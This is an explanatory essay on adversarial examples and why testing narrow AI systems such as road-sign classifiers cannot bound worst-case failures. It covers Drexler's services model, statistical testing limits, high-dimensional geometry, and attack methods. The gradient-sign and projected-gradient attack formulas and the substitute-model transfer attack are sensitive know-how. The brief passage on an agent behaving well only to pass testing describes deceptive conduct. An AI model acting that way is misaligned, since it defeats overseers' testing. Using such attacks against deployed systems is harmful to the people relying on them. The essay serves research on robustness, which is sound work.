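# Adversarial inputs and the limits of testing narrow AI systems

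## Why would a narrow AI system be easier to test?

A narrow AI system does one kind of job, such as reading road signs, translating sentences or playing Go. Engineers usually test such a system by giving it inputs of the kind it will meet in use, comparing its answers with the right ones and counting the mistakes. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen because the system gets it wrong. Researchers have found such inputs for systems that had passed their ordinary tests with very high scores, including image classifiers and Go programs stronger than any human player. The study of adversarial inputs is therefore partly about how much engineers can infer from a good score on ordinary inputs about how a system will handle the inputs an opponent will look for.

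### Trained models and held-out tests

A program that reads road signs for a car might receive a color picture from a camera and return one of forty labels, such as stop, yield or speed limit 50. If each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and every pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue, the program receives 3,072 whole numbers, each between 0 and 255.

The program learns what a stop sign looks like from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. It is a trained model, a long formula with perhaps a million adjustable numbers called parameters. The formula turns the 3,072 input numbers into forty scores, one for each label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are random too. Developers then run the formula on tens of thousands of photographs that people have labeled. After each batch, a training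 procedure computes how far the scores were from the correct labels and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the photographs, most of the answers are right, and the developers freeze the parameters.

Correct labels on the training photographs are weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a formula with a million adjustable numbers can fit the quirks of individual pictures. So developers set some photographs aside before training. They might train on 40,000 of 50,000 photographs and test the finished model on the other 10,000. If it labels 9,900 of those correctly, its measured accuracy is 99 percent.

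This held-out test works like an opinion poll. The held-out photographs are a random sample from some source, and the share of errors in the sample estimates the share of errors among all pictures from that source. Statisticians describe the source as a probability distribution, here called the test distribution, which specifies how likely each picture is to appear. If the photographers worked only in towns and by daylight, a snow-covered sign at night has a probability near zero under the test distribution, and the 99 percent result is almost no evidence of how the system handles such signs.

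### Average case and worst case

The 99 percent measures average-case performance, which is how well a system does on inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution. If *f(x)* is the model's answer to a picture *x* and *y(x)* is the correct answer, the average-case error under a distribution *D* is the probability that *f(x)* ≠ *y(x)* when *x* comes from *D*.

A system's worst-case performance is its performance on the allowed input it handles worst. Each label the system gives has a loss ℓ, a number that grows with the harm the label would cause. The loss might be 0 for a correct label, 1 for confusing two parking signs, and 100 for reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The worst-case loss over a set of allowed inputs *A* is the largest value of ℓ(*f(x)*, *y(x)*) over all *x* in *A*, where *f(x)* is the system's label and *y(x)* is the correct one.

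These two measures can differ greatly. If a model mislabels exactly one of a billion equally likely pictures, reading a stop sign as a speed limit, its average-case error is one in a billion, which is too small for any practical test to detect, but its worst-case loss is 100. Which measure should concern the carmaker more depends on how pictures reach the camera. If weather and traffic determine what the camera sees, the mislabeled picture will almost never appear. An adversary is a person, program or optimization process that chooses inputs in order to make the system fail. It may have trouble finding such a rare picture, but once it has, it can present the picture every time.

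The definition of the worst case doesn't specify which inputs are allowed. One choice is the intended domain, the inputs that the developers built the system to handle, which here are photographs of road signs. A much larger choice is the input space, every input the system will accept and answer. The classifier accepts any picture of 32 by 32 pixels. There are 256 to the power of 3,072 such pictures, a number with about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of them look like television static. A picture of a cat, a page of print or static will still receive one of the forty labels, because the classifier always computes forty scores and picks the highest.

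The size of that input space depends on the camera, not on how narrow the job is. A controller that switches a traffic light according to ten on/off sensors in the road, with no memory of earlier readings, also has a narrow job, but it has only 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, possible inputs. An engineer can try all of them in an afternoon and know the worst case without any statistics, whereas no one could try every possible input from the camera.

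### Drexler's case for services

Narrowness has been important in debates about AI safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI could consist of many services rather than a single general agent pursuing its own goals in the world. Each service would deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time, and some would build new services. His examples of existing services include translating languages, recognizing faces and beating Go masters. In an earlier talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) called the Go program AlphaZero superintelligent within its narrow domain.

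Drexler claims several advantages for this design, including easier testing. Developers who build a system from distinct parts can test each part as well as the whole, and they can reuse a part that has performed well, such as a vision component, in a new product. A carmaker could test the road-sign classifier separately from the car and later put the same classifier in a truck. Each released version can also be fixed, with learning done only on the developer's side, so that the software in the car remains the same as what the testers examined.

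Drexler's most distinctive argument is that developers can test a component separately, or in several different test settings, without the ambiguity that agent-level goals and possible incentives for deception would introduce. If an agent with goals about the world behaves well in a test, it may be disposed to behave well, or it may be behaving well because passing the test gets it released. A tester who observes only the behavior cannot tell which. The road-sign classifier gains nothing from being installed in a car, and it assigns the same label to the same 3,072 numbers on the test bench and in the street.

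A system may behave differently in use than in testing, either because it responds to being tested or because the inputs in use are different. Using bounded components without goals removes the first cause, which is a substantial advantage, but does not reduce the second.

Drexler relies on adversarial tests as well as held-out tests. He says that a world of independent services makes red-team exercises possible, in which one team attacks a system while another defends it, and he expects such checks to work even for superintelligent systems. For models that predict human approval, he suggests holding a public contest to fool the model and adding the successful cases to its training data. This is a broader idea of testing than the held-out test, but a failed attack is also limited evidence.

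For systems such as self-driving cars, he adds a defense that starts after release. If *N* cars send their experience to one developer, and the developer promptly corrects the cause of each new error, the probability that any given car meets a given error is at most 1/*N*. With a million cars, that is at most one in a million, provided that errors occur by chance. An adversary can make them occur deliberately, because a picture that fools one car fools every car running the same software, and the adversary can show it to many of them before the developer corrects the error.

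### What optimization takes out of a system

The claims about testing depend on a further claim, that a narrow system lacks abilities its task does not need. Drexler argues that for bounded tasks, stronger optimization, meaning a more powerful search for designs that score well, makes a system less capable in general and so less dangerous. Discussions of AI risk had often assumed the opposite. Just as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers, an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Unneeded abilities use computation, and if the developers penalize that use when scoring designs, optimization will remove them. The argument requires that the objective be bounded in space, time and scope, and that the developers penalize both the resources the system consumes and its effects outside the task.

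The conclusion is easy to believe for the road-sign classifier, because training that favors small, fast models will not produce a hidden ability to plan. Testers therefore don't need to look for one.

But a system can give an answer even when it lacks the relevant ability. The classifier can't recognize cats, yet it still labels a picture of a cat. Its parameters were tuned only on the photographs in the training set, so its labels for pictures unlike those are a by-product of that tuning. Drexler similarly observes that remote side effects add nothing to a bounded objective, so the system is not actively optimized to produce them. He means this as reassurance, and it is fairly reassuring about side effects, but less so about answers to unfamiliar pictures, because training didn't push those answers toward being right either.

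Machine translation, Drexler's main example of a safe service, has the same feature. He describes a translator as a function from strings of characters to strings of characters. Its developers never formally define translation or set the limits of the task; its scope is implicit in the training data, the measure of quality and the limits on resources. Drexler sees this as an advantage, because nobody has to solve the difficult problem of specifying the task. For a tester it is also a drawback, because the function accepts every string, including gibberish, and nobody has written down which strings belong to the intended domain.

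### What early readers said about testing

Most of the early discussion of Drexler's proposal was about whether separate services could compete with unified agents, and testing came up only in passing. Rohin Shah's (2019) summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, repeated the suggestion that developers train some services to check new ones adversarially. In the comments, Shah went further, writing that safety in such a world already depends on having services for testing, red teaming and monitoring. Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that the services that make the others safe might be among the harder ones to build, and so arrive late.

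Shah also gave a reason to expect testable parts. People tend to build systems from pieces they can understand and predict, and to join them in ways that permit some guarantee about the whole. But he expected that a single model, trained end to end from raw input to final result, would eventually outperform an assembly of parts, leaving fewer parts to test separately. He said he would also still worry about inner optimizers, trained models that themselves search for ways to reach some objective. One of those inside a service could bring back the ambiguity that Drexler wanted to avoid. Shah also pointed out that where AI systems take high-impact actions, a single wrong one could be catastrophic, which is a worst-case standard, although he did not call it that.

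Richard Ngo (2019) wrote that more powerful AI services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* does not discuss testing as such, but by this reasoning a weak service such as a road-sign classifier should be among the easiest to make safe, so a failure there is more significant than one in a general system. Ngo also observed that Comprehensive AI Services requires every service to perform a specific, known task. Testers need a known task too, because it gives them correct answers to compare outputs with. When Ngo imagined a model that learns from court documents to imitate lawyers, he supposed it might do so well enough to replace them "in most cases", which is an average-case standard.

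A later criticism of Drexler's report on "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS) bears on the argument from optimization. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum more than four years after the report, objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many tasks, and left readers picturing a new model trained from scratch for each task. A service made by adapting a general model may well keep abilities that its task doesn't require, and testers cannot assume that those abilities are absent. The objection has little force against a small model trained only on road signs, which remains the easiest case to test.

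### The argument, step by step

Drexler's own claim is that bounded tasks make testing easier and its results clearer. It is tempting to go on from there to a stronger conclusion, that testing a narrow system tells its developers how it will behave. For the road-sign classifier, a reconstruction of the stronger argument runs like this:

1. The classifier has one bounded task, labeling road signs. Drexler states this premise for services in general.
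2. The version that the testers examine is the version that drivers receive. He states that released AI systems can be fixed in this way.
3. Because the task is narrow, the relevant inputs are few in kind: forty designs, in varying light and weather, from varying distances and angles. This belongs to the reconstruction. Drexler does say that a system's information and competencies have fuzzy but real bounds, but that is a claim about what the system can do and leaves open what people may feed into it.
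4. Developers can therefore sample the relevant inputs and check the answers. He says that practical systems with bounded tasks undergo testing and validation before deployment. That a sample can cover everything relevant is the reconstruction's addition.
5. If the classifier does well on the sample, it does well across the intended domain. This is again the reconstruction's, though Drexler comes close when he speaks of well-tested components "capable of good generalization within their domains".
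6. So the developers know how the classifier will behave in use. Drexler does not claim this. He says that testing adds to developers' knowledge of possible failures and that predictable behavior contributes to safety even when it is imperfect. He also names adversarial manipulation among the conventional risks that rapid progress in AI makes more urgent.

Adversarial inputs undermine the inference from step 5 to step 6. The argument up to step 5 covers only the intended domain, but the conclusion covers whatever reaches the classifier in use, which can be any picture in the input space. The inference therefore assumes that the pictures arriving in use come from the intended domain, in roughly the same proportions as in the test. This is nearly true on an ordinary drive, but not when someone else chooses the pictures.

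Step 5 is also weaker than it looks. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a road sign, and a human driver would still stop. But the developers may never have decided whether such a sign belongs to the intended domain, and a collection of street photographs is unlikely to include that sticker in that position. A system can perform well on average over its domain and still fail on some inputs within it. For example, weak Go players have beaten superhuman programs using only legal moves.

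An adversary may be able to use only part of the input space. The attack surface is the set of inputs that an adversary can make the system process. For someone who has broken into the car's computer and can supply the 3,072 numbers directly, it is the entire input space. Someone at the roadside can only place objects in front of the camera, and distance, blur and changing light limit the resulting pictures. They can still use stickers, paint and printed posters.

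## What does a passed test prove about inputs nobody tried?

The road-sign classifier mislabeled 100 of the 10,000 photographs in its held-out test. Suppose the developers look through those 100 mistakes and find no stop sign read as a speed limit sign, the confusion they fear most. Finding no cases in 10,000 photographs limits how high the rate of that confusion can plausibly be on photographs they haven't tried, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

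### The 3/n rule

Let *p* be the unknown probability that a random photograph from the test distribution produces the dangerous confusion. One photograph avoids it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent photographs all avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a clean run would be very lucky. By convention statisticians set the limit where that luck has a probability of 5 percent:

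(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 by taking logarithms, where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of clean tests. The left side becomes *n* × ln(1 − *p*), which for small *p* is almost exactly −*np*, and the right side becomes ln 0.05, or about −3. So *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the developers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. After 1,000,000, the limit is 3 in a million. For 99.9 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9.

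The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 percent of such test campaigns would finish without a failure. Saying how probable it is that the rate is low also requires a prior belief about the rate. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that only some of the usual "uninformative" priors lead to the same 3/*n*. The rule limits the probability of failure, and they object to reading the 3 as a limit on the number of failures in a future trial.

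The number *n* should count only the inputs that the claim is about. If only 250 of the 10,000 photographs show stop signs, the limit on the share of stop signs that the classifier misreads in this way is 3/250, or 1.2 percent, rather than 0.03 percent. The tests also have to be independent. Ten thousand video frames from one drive down one street are closer to a few dozen tests than to 10,000.

### Software that must almost never fail

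Aviation engineers faced the limits of this arithmetic long before image classifiers became a concern. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

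Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. That rate means one failure in about ten billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see one. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

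Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. Testers might fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the extrapolation reached the target only after 23 fixes, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear. Or developers might have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two of the three would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make the next one fail too. Someone trying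 to make all the versions fail would look for those hard inputs.

A system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly needs less testing time, because the amount of testing depends on how many inputs it must handle correctly. In Butler and Finelli's example, with a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.1 million. The road-sign classifier has a similar advantage because it can process stored photographs much faster than a car passes signs. But Butler and Finelli add that testers must determine whether each answer is right. By the 3/*n* rule, a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires three billion correctly labeled photographs, and a person who labeled one every second without sleeping would need 95 years.

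Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They started from a prior belief meant to represent complete ignorance and calculated how a period without failures should change it. Under that prior, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t* hours, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion of them first. A strong prior belief can make up for missing test hours, but an observer who tests for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the system will probably last a million must more or less have believed it beforehand. They concluded that there was no way to validate such high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical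 testing for the most critical software, but also recognizes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

All these figures assume that the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs the program receives in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

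### When someone else picks the inputs

If testers know how the mix of inputs will change, they can carry some of their result over. Let *P* be the test distribution, *Q* the distribution in use, and *F* the set of pictures on which the classifier fails. The failure rate in use, *Q(F)*, is the sum of *Q(x)* over every picture *x* in *F*. Each term can be rewritten as the ratio *Q(x)/P(x)* times *P(x)*. If *M* is the largest value that this ratio takes for any picture, then no term is larger than *M* × *P(x)*, and adding them up gives

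*Q(F)* ≤ *M* × *P(F)*

Suppose snow covers the sign in one test photograph in 1,000 but in one in ten photographs taken during a northern winter, and nothing else about the photographs changes. Then *M* is 100. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit on the winter failure rate is 100 times 3 in 10,000, or 3 percent. After a million clean tests, it is 0.03 percent. The tests still limit winter failures, though less tightly than failures under the original test conditions. If the photographers never worked in snow, *P(x)* is zero for snowy pictures, so the ratio has no upper limit and the tests place no limit on failures in snow.

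An adversary changes the mix of inputs much more than the weather does. The classifier in the earlier example mislabels exactly one of a billion equally likely pictures. A campaign of a million random tests has about a one in a thousand chance of including that picture, so about 999 campaigns in 1,000 find no failures, and the developers truthfully report a failure rate below 3 in a million. An adversary who knows the picture and always shows it raises its probability from *P(x)* = 10⁻⁹ to *Q(x)* = 1. *M* is then a billion, and the limit *M* × *P(F)* is 1, which is also the actual failure rate.

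The developers' report is still true of random pictures from *P*, but multiplying their limit of 3 in a million by an *M* of a billion gives 3,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

An adversary sampling at random would have as little chance of finding the picture as the testers did, but real attackers usually use the model's own scores to guide their search. The search is also much easier if some failures are close to ordinary inputs, and in spaces with many dimensions, even a very rare kind of failure can be close to almost every input.

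### Rare and nearby

A system that fails on only one in a million possible inputs can still have a failure close to most inputs when each input consists of 3,072 numbers. When each input is only three numbers, the failures can be confined to a small region far from nearly all other inputs.

The clearest case is an artificial one in which every input is a list of 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distance between two inputs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A typical input has a length of about 55, the square root of 3,072, and two random inputs are about 78 apart.

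Suppose the system fails whenever the first number is above 4.75. That happens about once in a million inputs. But in a typical input the first number is near 0, and raising it by about 4.75 makes the system fail, even if the other 3,071 numbers stay the same. Half of all inputs need a change of 4.75 or less, which is under a tenth of an input's length. About 99 percent need 7.1 or less.

Random noise of the same size would hardly ever reveal this, because only a step in the right direction works. A random step of length 4.75 is spread over all 3,072 numbers and typically moves the first one by less than 0.1. It raises the chance of a failure from 1 in a million to about 1.1 in a million.

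This example has a very simple failure set, and one might hope that a different shape would keep failures farther away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, rules that out. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use it in this form: if errors have probability *μ*, less than one half, and each number has standard deviation *σ*, then

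median distance to the nearest error ≤ −*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

Φ⁻¹(*μ*) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable falls below with probability *μ*. For one in a million, it is −4.75. The theorem is related to the problem of enclosing a given area with the shortest fence, which a circle solves. Here, among sets with the same probability, the one farthest from everything else is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all points whose first number is above 4.75. Scattering the same probability over many small patches can't increase the median distance.

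| Error rate | Largest possible median distance to an error | Share of typical input length | Clean tests needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4% | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 9% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 11% | 3 billion |

Cutting the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion raises the limit only from 4.75 to 6.0, but testers must check a thousand times as many inputs to confirm the improvement.

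The limit does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of an input does. With three numbers per input, that length is only 1.7, so an error 4.75 away is remote. The theorem does not apply to a system with no errors, but a test that finds no errors cannot distinguish that system from one with very rare errors.

### Twenty million clean tests

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task where they could observe this. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to identify which sphere the point is on. The task is very narrow, and every input has a known correct answer.

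Researchers trained a neural network on 50 million points to tell two concentric spheres apart, then tested it on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. It made no mistakes. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate on each sphere was below 3 in 10 million, with 95 percent confidence. The researchers then ran a search that started from a random point on a sphere and moved toward points that the network handled worse. The search stayed on the same sphere, so it never left the intended domain. It found errors, and on the inner sphere they lay at an average distance of only 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

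The group also proved a version of the isoperimetric limit for spheres. A model's error rate, whatever its design, limits the average distance from an input to the nearest error, and that limit shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. They trained 60 networks of three different designs, and the distances they measured were all close to the theoretical maximum. So on this task the nearby errors were not peculiar to one design, and at those error rates they could not have been much farther away.

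A simpler network in the same study shows where such errors can come from. Its decision depends on 500 coefficients, one for each direction in a rotated version of the space, and it makes no errors if every coefficient lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it also passed all 20 million tests, yet 325 of its coefficients were outside that range. The wrong coefficients average out on a typical point, but the network can misclassify a point that lies mostly along a direction whose coefficient is badly wrong. Gilmer and colleagues estimate this network's error rate at around 10⁻²⁰, which is too low for any practical amount of random testing to distinguish from zero.

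When the researchers trained the same network on an unlimited supply of fresh points, all 500 coefficients ended up in range and it made no errors. They could confirm this by reading the coefficients, but not by sampling. In another run, they started training from a setting that gave perfect accuracy. Because training minimized average loss, that loss kept improving even as the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again.

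### From spheres to photographs

Ford and colleagues looked for the same link in real image classifiers. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs with 3,072 numbers each, like the road-sign pictures, and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. They made copies of a photograph, added random bell-curve noise to every value, and measured how often the classifier got the copies wrong.

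If a classifier has a flat boundary, its error rate on noisy copies of a photograph determines the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes errors 1 percent of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy copies are about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found the nearest errors at roughly the distances a flat boundary would give. On that evidence, the tiny changes that fool a classifier and its ordinary mistakes on grainy pictures are largely the same weakness.

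The theorem limits the distance to an error only from a typical *noisy* photograph. It does not apply to the clean photograph at the center of the noisy ones, where the link between errors in noise and nearby errors rests on measurement. The link is still useful to testers because errors in noise are easy to count. But Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise (a standard deviation of 0.6), the error rate must fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest errors can be more than 5.0 away, and in ImageNet pictures a change smaller than that can be almost invisible. Training on noise doesn't get close to that error rate. A network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with moderate noise was 99.9 percent accurate on its noisy training pictures and 77.5 percent accurate on new ones.

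Real photographs without added noise also aren't spread out like points on a sphere. Neighboring pixels vary together, so a collection of images varies a lot in a few directions and little in most others. Errors can therefore be both rare and far from a typical image. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by constructing a set that contained 1 percent of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with a 0.7 percent error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry required. Ford and colleagues found another exception on MNIST. A network trained to withstand small changes did so, but it classified only 78 percent of noisy images correctly, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary network.

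Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, looked for sets that contain about 5 percent of CIFAR-10 images, a realistic error rate, and have as few other images as possible nearby. They counted an image as nearby if changing each color value by at most 8 steps out of 255 could move it into the set. Only 6.3 percent of images were in or near their best set. An earlier method, from *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), had given 18.1 percent, which was already low enough to conclude that geometry could not be the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues say it is not even an important reason for the image collections they studied. Their result shows that a classifier with a 5 percent error rate could in principle be much more robust than existing ones. It doesn't show how to train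 one, because they define that classifier using the correct labels, and they say it may not be learnable.

The number of dimensions still matters, though. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) took three image collections, of vegetable seeds, food and AI-generated pictures, and made copies of each at several resolutions. As the resolution rose, each class of image occupied a rapidly shrinking share of the space of possible images. This violates the theorems' assumptions so badly that when the group applied one of them to its measurements, the guaranteed minimum probability of a nearby error came out below zero, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Yet when they attacked 192 trained networks, the attacks consistently got easier at higher resolution. For one classifier of seed photographs,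 the average squared change per pixel that was enough to fool it on 90 percent of images fell tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. They leave open whether the cause is how high-dimensional geometry interacts with real images or how neural networks are built.

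## How can a tiny change defeat an accurate image classifier?

Researchers found that classifiers could mislabel images very close to ordinary photographs several years before they studied the geometry behind these errors. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a trained network labeled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In ImageNet photographs, the changes were too small for a person to notice.

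### The search for the smallest change

Let *x* be the original picture as a list of pixel values, and *r* the list of changes to those values. The attacker picks a wrong label and looks for the smallest *r* that makes the network give that label to *x* + *r*, while keeping every pixel value within the permitted range. The exact minimum is hard to find when the network is deep, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard optimization routine that improves a first guess through repeated small corrections.

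Random changes were much less effective. When the group added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still labeled about half of them correctly. It labeled none of the adversarial digits correctly, even though the group had changed those far less. The group suggested that the inputs that cause these errors are rare but so widely scattered that one lies near almost every test picture.

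Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. A picture altered to fool one network often fools another with a different design or different training data, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). So an attacker may not need a copy of the carmaker's road-sign classifier. They can train a substitute on similar photographs, alter pictures to fool it, and try those pictures on the car.

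### One step along the gradient

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one calculation, which reuses the machinery of training. Training adjusts the parameters *θ* to reduce the loss *J*. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss would change if each pixel value moved slightly. That list of numbers, one per pixel value, is the gradient with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓ*J*. The attacker then changes the picture to increase the loss:

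*x′* = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *y* is the correct label, and sign replaces each positive number in the gradient with +1 and each negative number with −1. The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel value by *ε*, whichever would raise the loss. *ε* is the perturbation budget, the most that any single value may change. Goodfellow and colleagues called this attack the fast gradient sign method.

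The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" starts with a photograph of a panda, which a network called GoogLeNet labeled correctly with 57.7 percent confidence. Changing each pixel value by about one brightness level out of 256 left the picture looking the same to a person, but GoogLeNet then labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

One large step works best if the gradient stays the same along the way. In a deep network it usually doesn't, so in 2016 Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio proposed taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives the rule as

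*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* × sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

where *α* is the step size. The clip operation pulls any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original back to the limit. Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, the step is 2, and a pixel value starts at 100. It may move to 102, 104, 106 and 108, but a fifth step in the same direction leaves it at 108. If the gradient changes sign on the way, the value turns back. A common version, projected gradient descent, begins from a random point within the budget.

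### Many small pushes in the same direction

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows why such small changes can matter. It takes a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results to get the score for one label. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

An adversary who knows the weights adds 1/255, one brightness level, wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 1/255 wherever it is negative. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004. But all the changes push the same way, so the score rises by

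150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the other scores stay the same, adding 5.9 to one score multiplies the odds of that label by more than 360. A label with a probability of 1 percent then rises to about 79 percent.

Now suppose a tester changes each value by the same amount but picks the signs by tossing a coin. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The sum of *n* random signs is typically about √*n* in size, so the score typically moves by

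√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The adversary's shift is 388 times as large as the tester's, although no pixel value has changed by more than it did in the tester's picture. Coin tosses could produce the adversary's pattern, but the chance that they achieve even a tenth of its effect is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. A tester could therefore try random noise of this size for years and conclude that the classifier was very stable. Ford and colleagues did predict nearby errors from noise, but their noise moved a picture many times farther than an attack needs to.

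Training on noisy images is also a poor defense. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with a network that reads MNIST digits. Without special training, the network mislabeled 89.4 percent of the images produced by their one-step attack. After training on digits with ±*ε* randomly added to each pixel, the same kind of network still mislabeled 86.2 percent.

### Why the errors are there

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks fail for essentially the same reason as the hand-worked classifier. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train, but in a nearly linear network the effects of many small input changes add up. They pointed out that an attack designed for linear models also worked on deep ones, and that models with no depth at all were vulnerable too. Extreme nonlinearity, a popular explanation at the time, therefore could not be necessary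 for the vulnerability.

Later measurements count against the strict form of this account, in which the network is linear around a picture. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, like a surface made of small planes, and researchers can compute where a straight line through the input space crosses from one piece to the next. If the strict account were right, a picture and its adversarial copy would lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they usually don't, and that a line in the direction of the attack crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction. Small pushes can still add up across many pieces, so this adding up may be part of the explanation.

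Another explanation is that the cause lies in the photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they contain faint patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. Training rewards whatever predicts the label, so networks learn to use these patterns, and an attacker can overwrite them with a small change.

In one experiment, researchers altered photographs slightly until an ordinary network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then used that label for training. A picture that anyone would recognize as a dog might now be labeled "cat." A new network trained only on these pictures labeled unaltered photographs far better than chance. The visible dogs could only have misled it about cats, so it must have learned something true about cats from the tiny alterations. In a companion experiment, the researchers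 built a training set that kept only the patterns that survive attack, and ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network.

If networks rely on faint patterns in photographs, a held-out test can't expose the problem, because the held-out photographs contain the same patterns and relying on them raises the score. Separately trained networks would also pick up the same patterns, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how real the patterns are, because they are useful to networks trained on labeled pictures but much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. So the patterns could depend partly on the training method, not only on the photographs.

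A more recent explanation returns to geometry, this time the geometry of what the network has learned. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all pictures that a network assigns to one label with more than 90 percent confidence. They collected samples from this set by starting with random static and following the gradient until the network was confident. Then they estimated in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, their measure is

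(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

which is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the number of dimensions if it is spread evenly. Photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class scored about 10. The pictures that an ordinary network confidently gave the same label scored about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and to people they looked like static.

A set that extends in nearly every direction can come close to any picture, but a tiny ball also extends in every direction and may be far from everything, so Salvatore and colleagues measured distances too. Across 18 networks, sets with more dimensions were closer to random pictures, and the networks that had them were easier to attack. Even the most robust networks had sets with about 250 dimensions. These are correlations, and robust training might reduce the number of dimensions and the vulnerability separately. The results still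 show that the pictures a network confidently labels "cat" include an enormous number that contain no cat.

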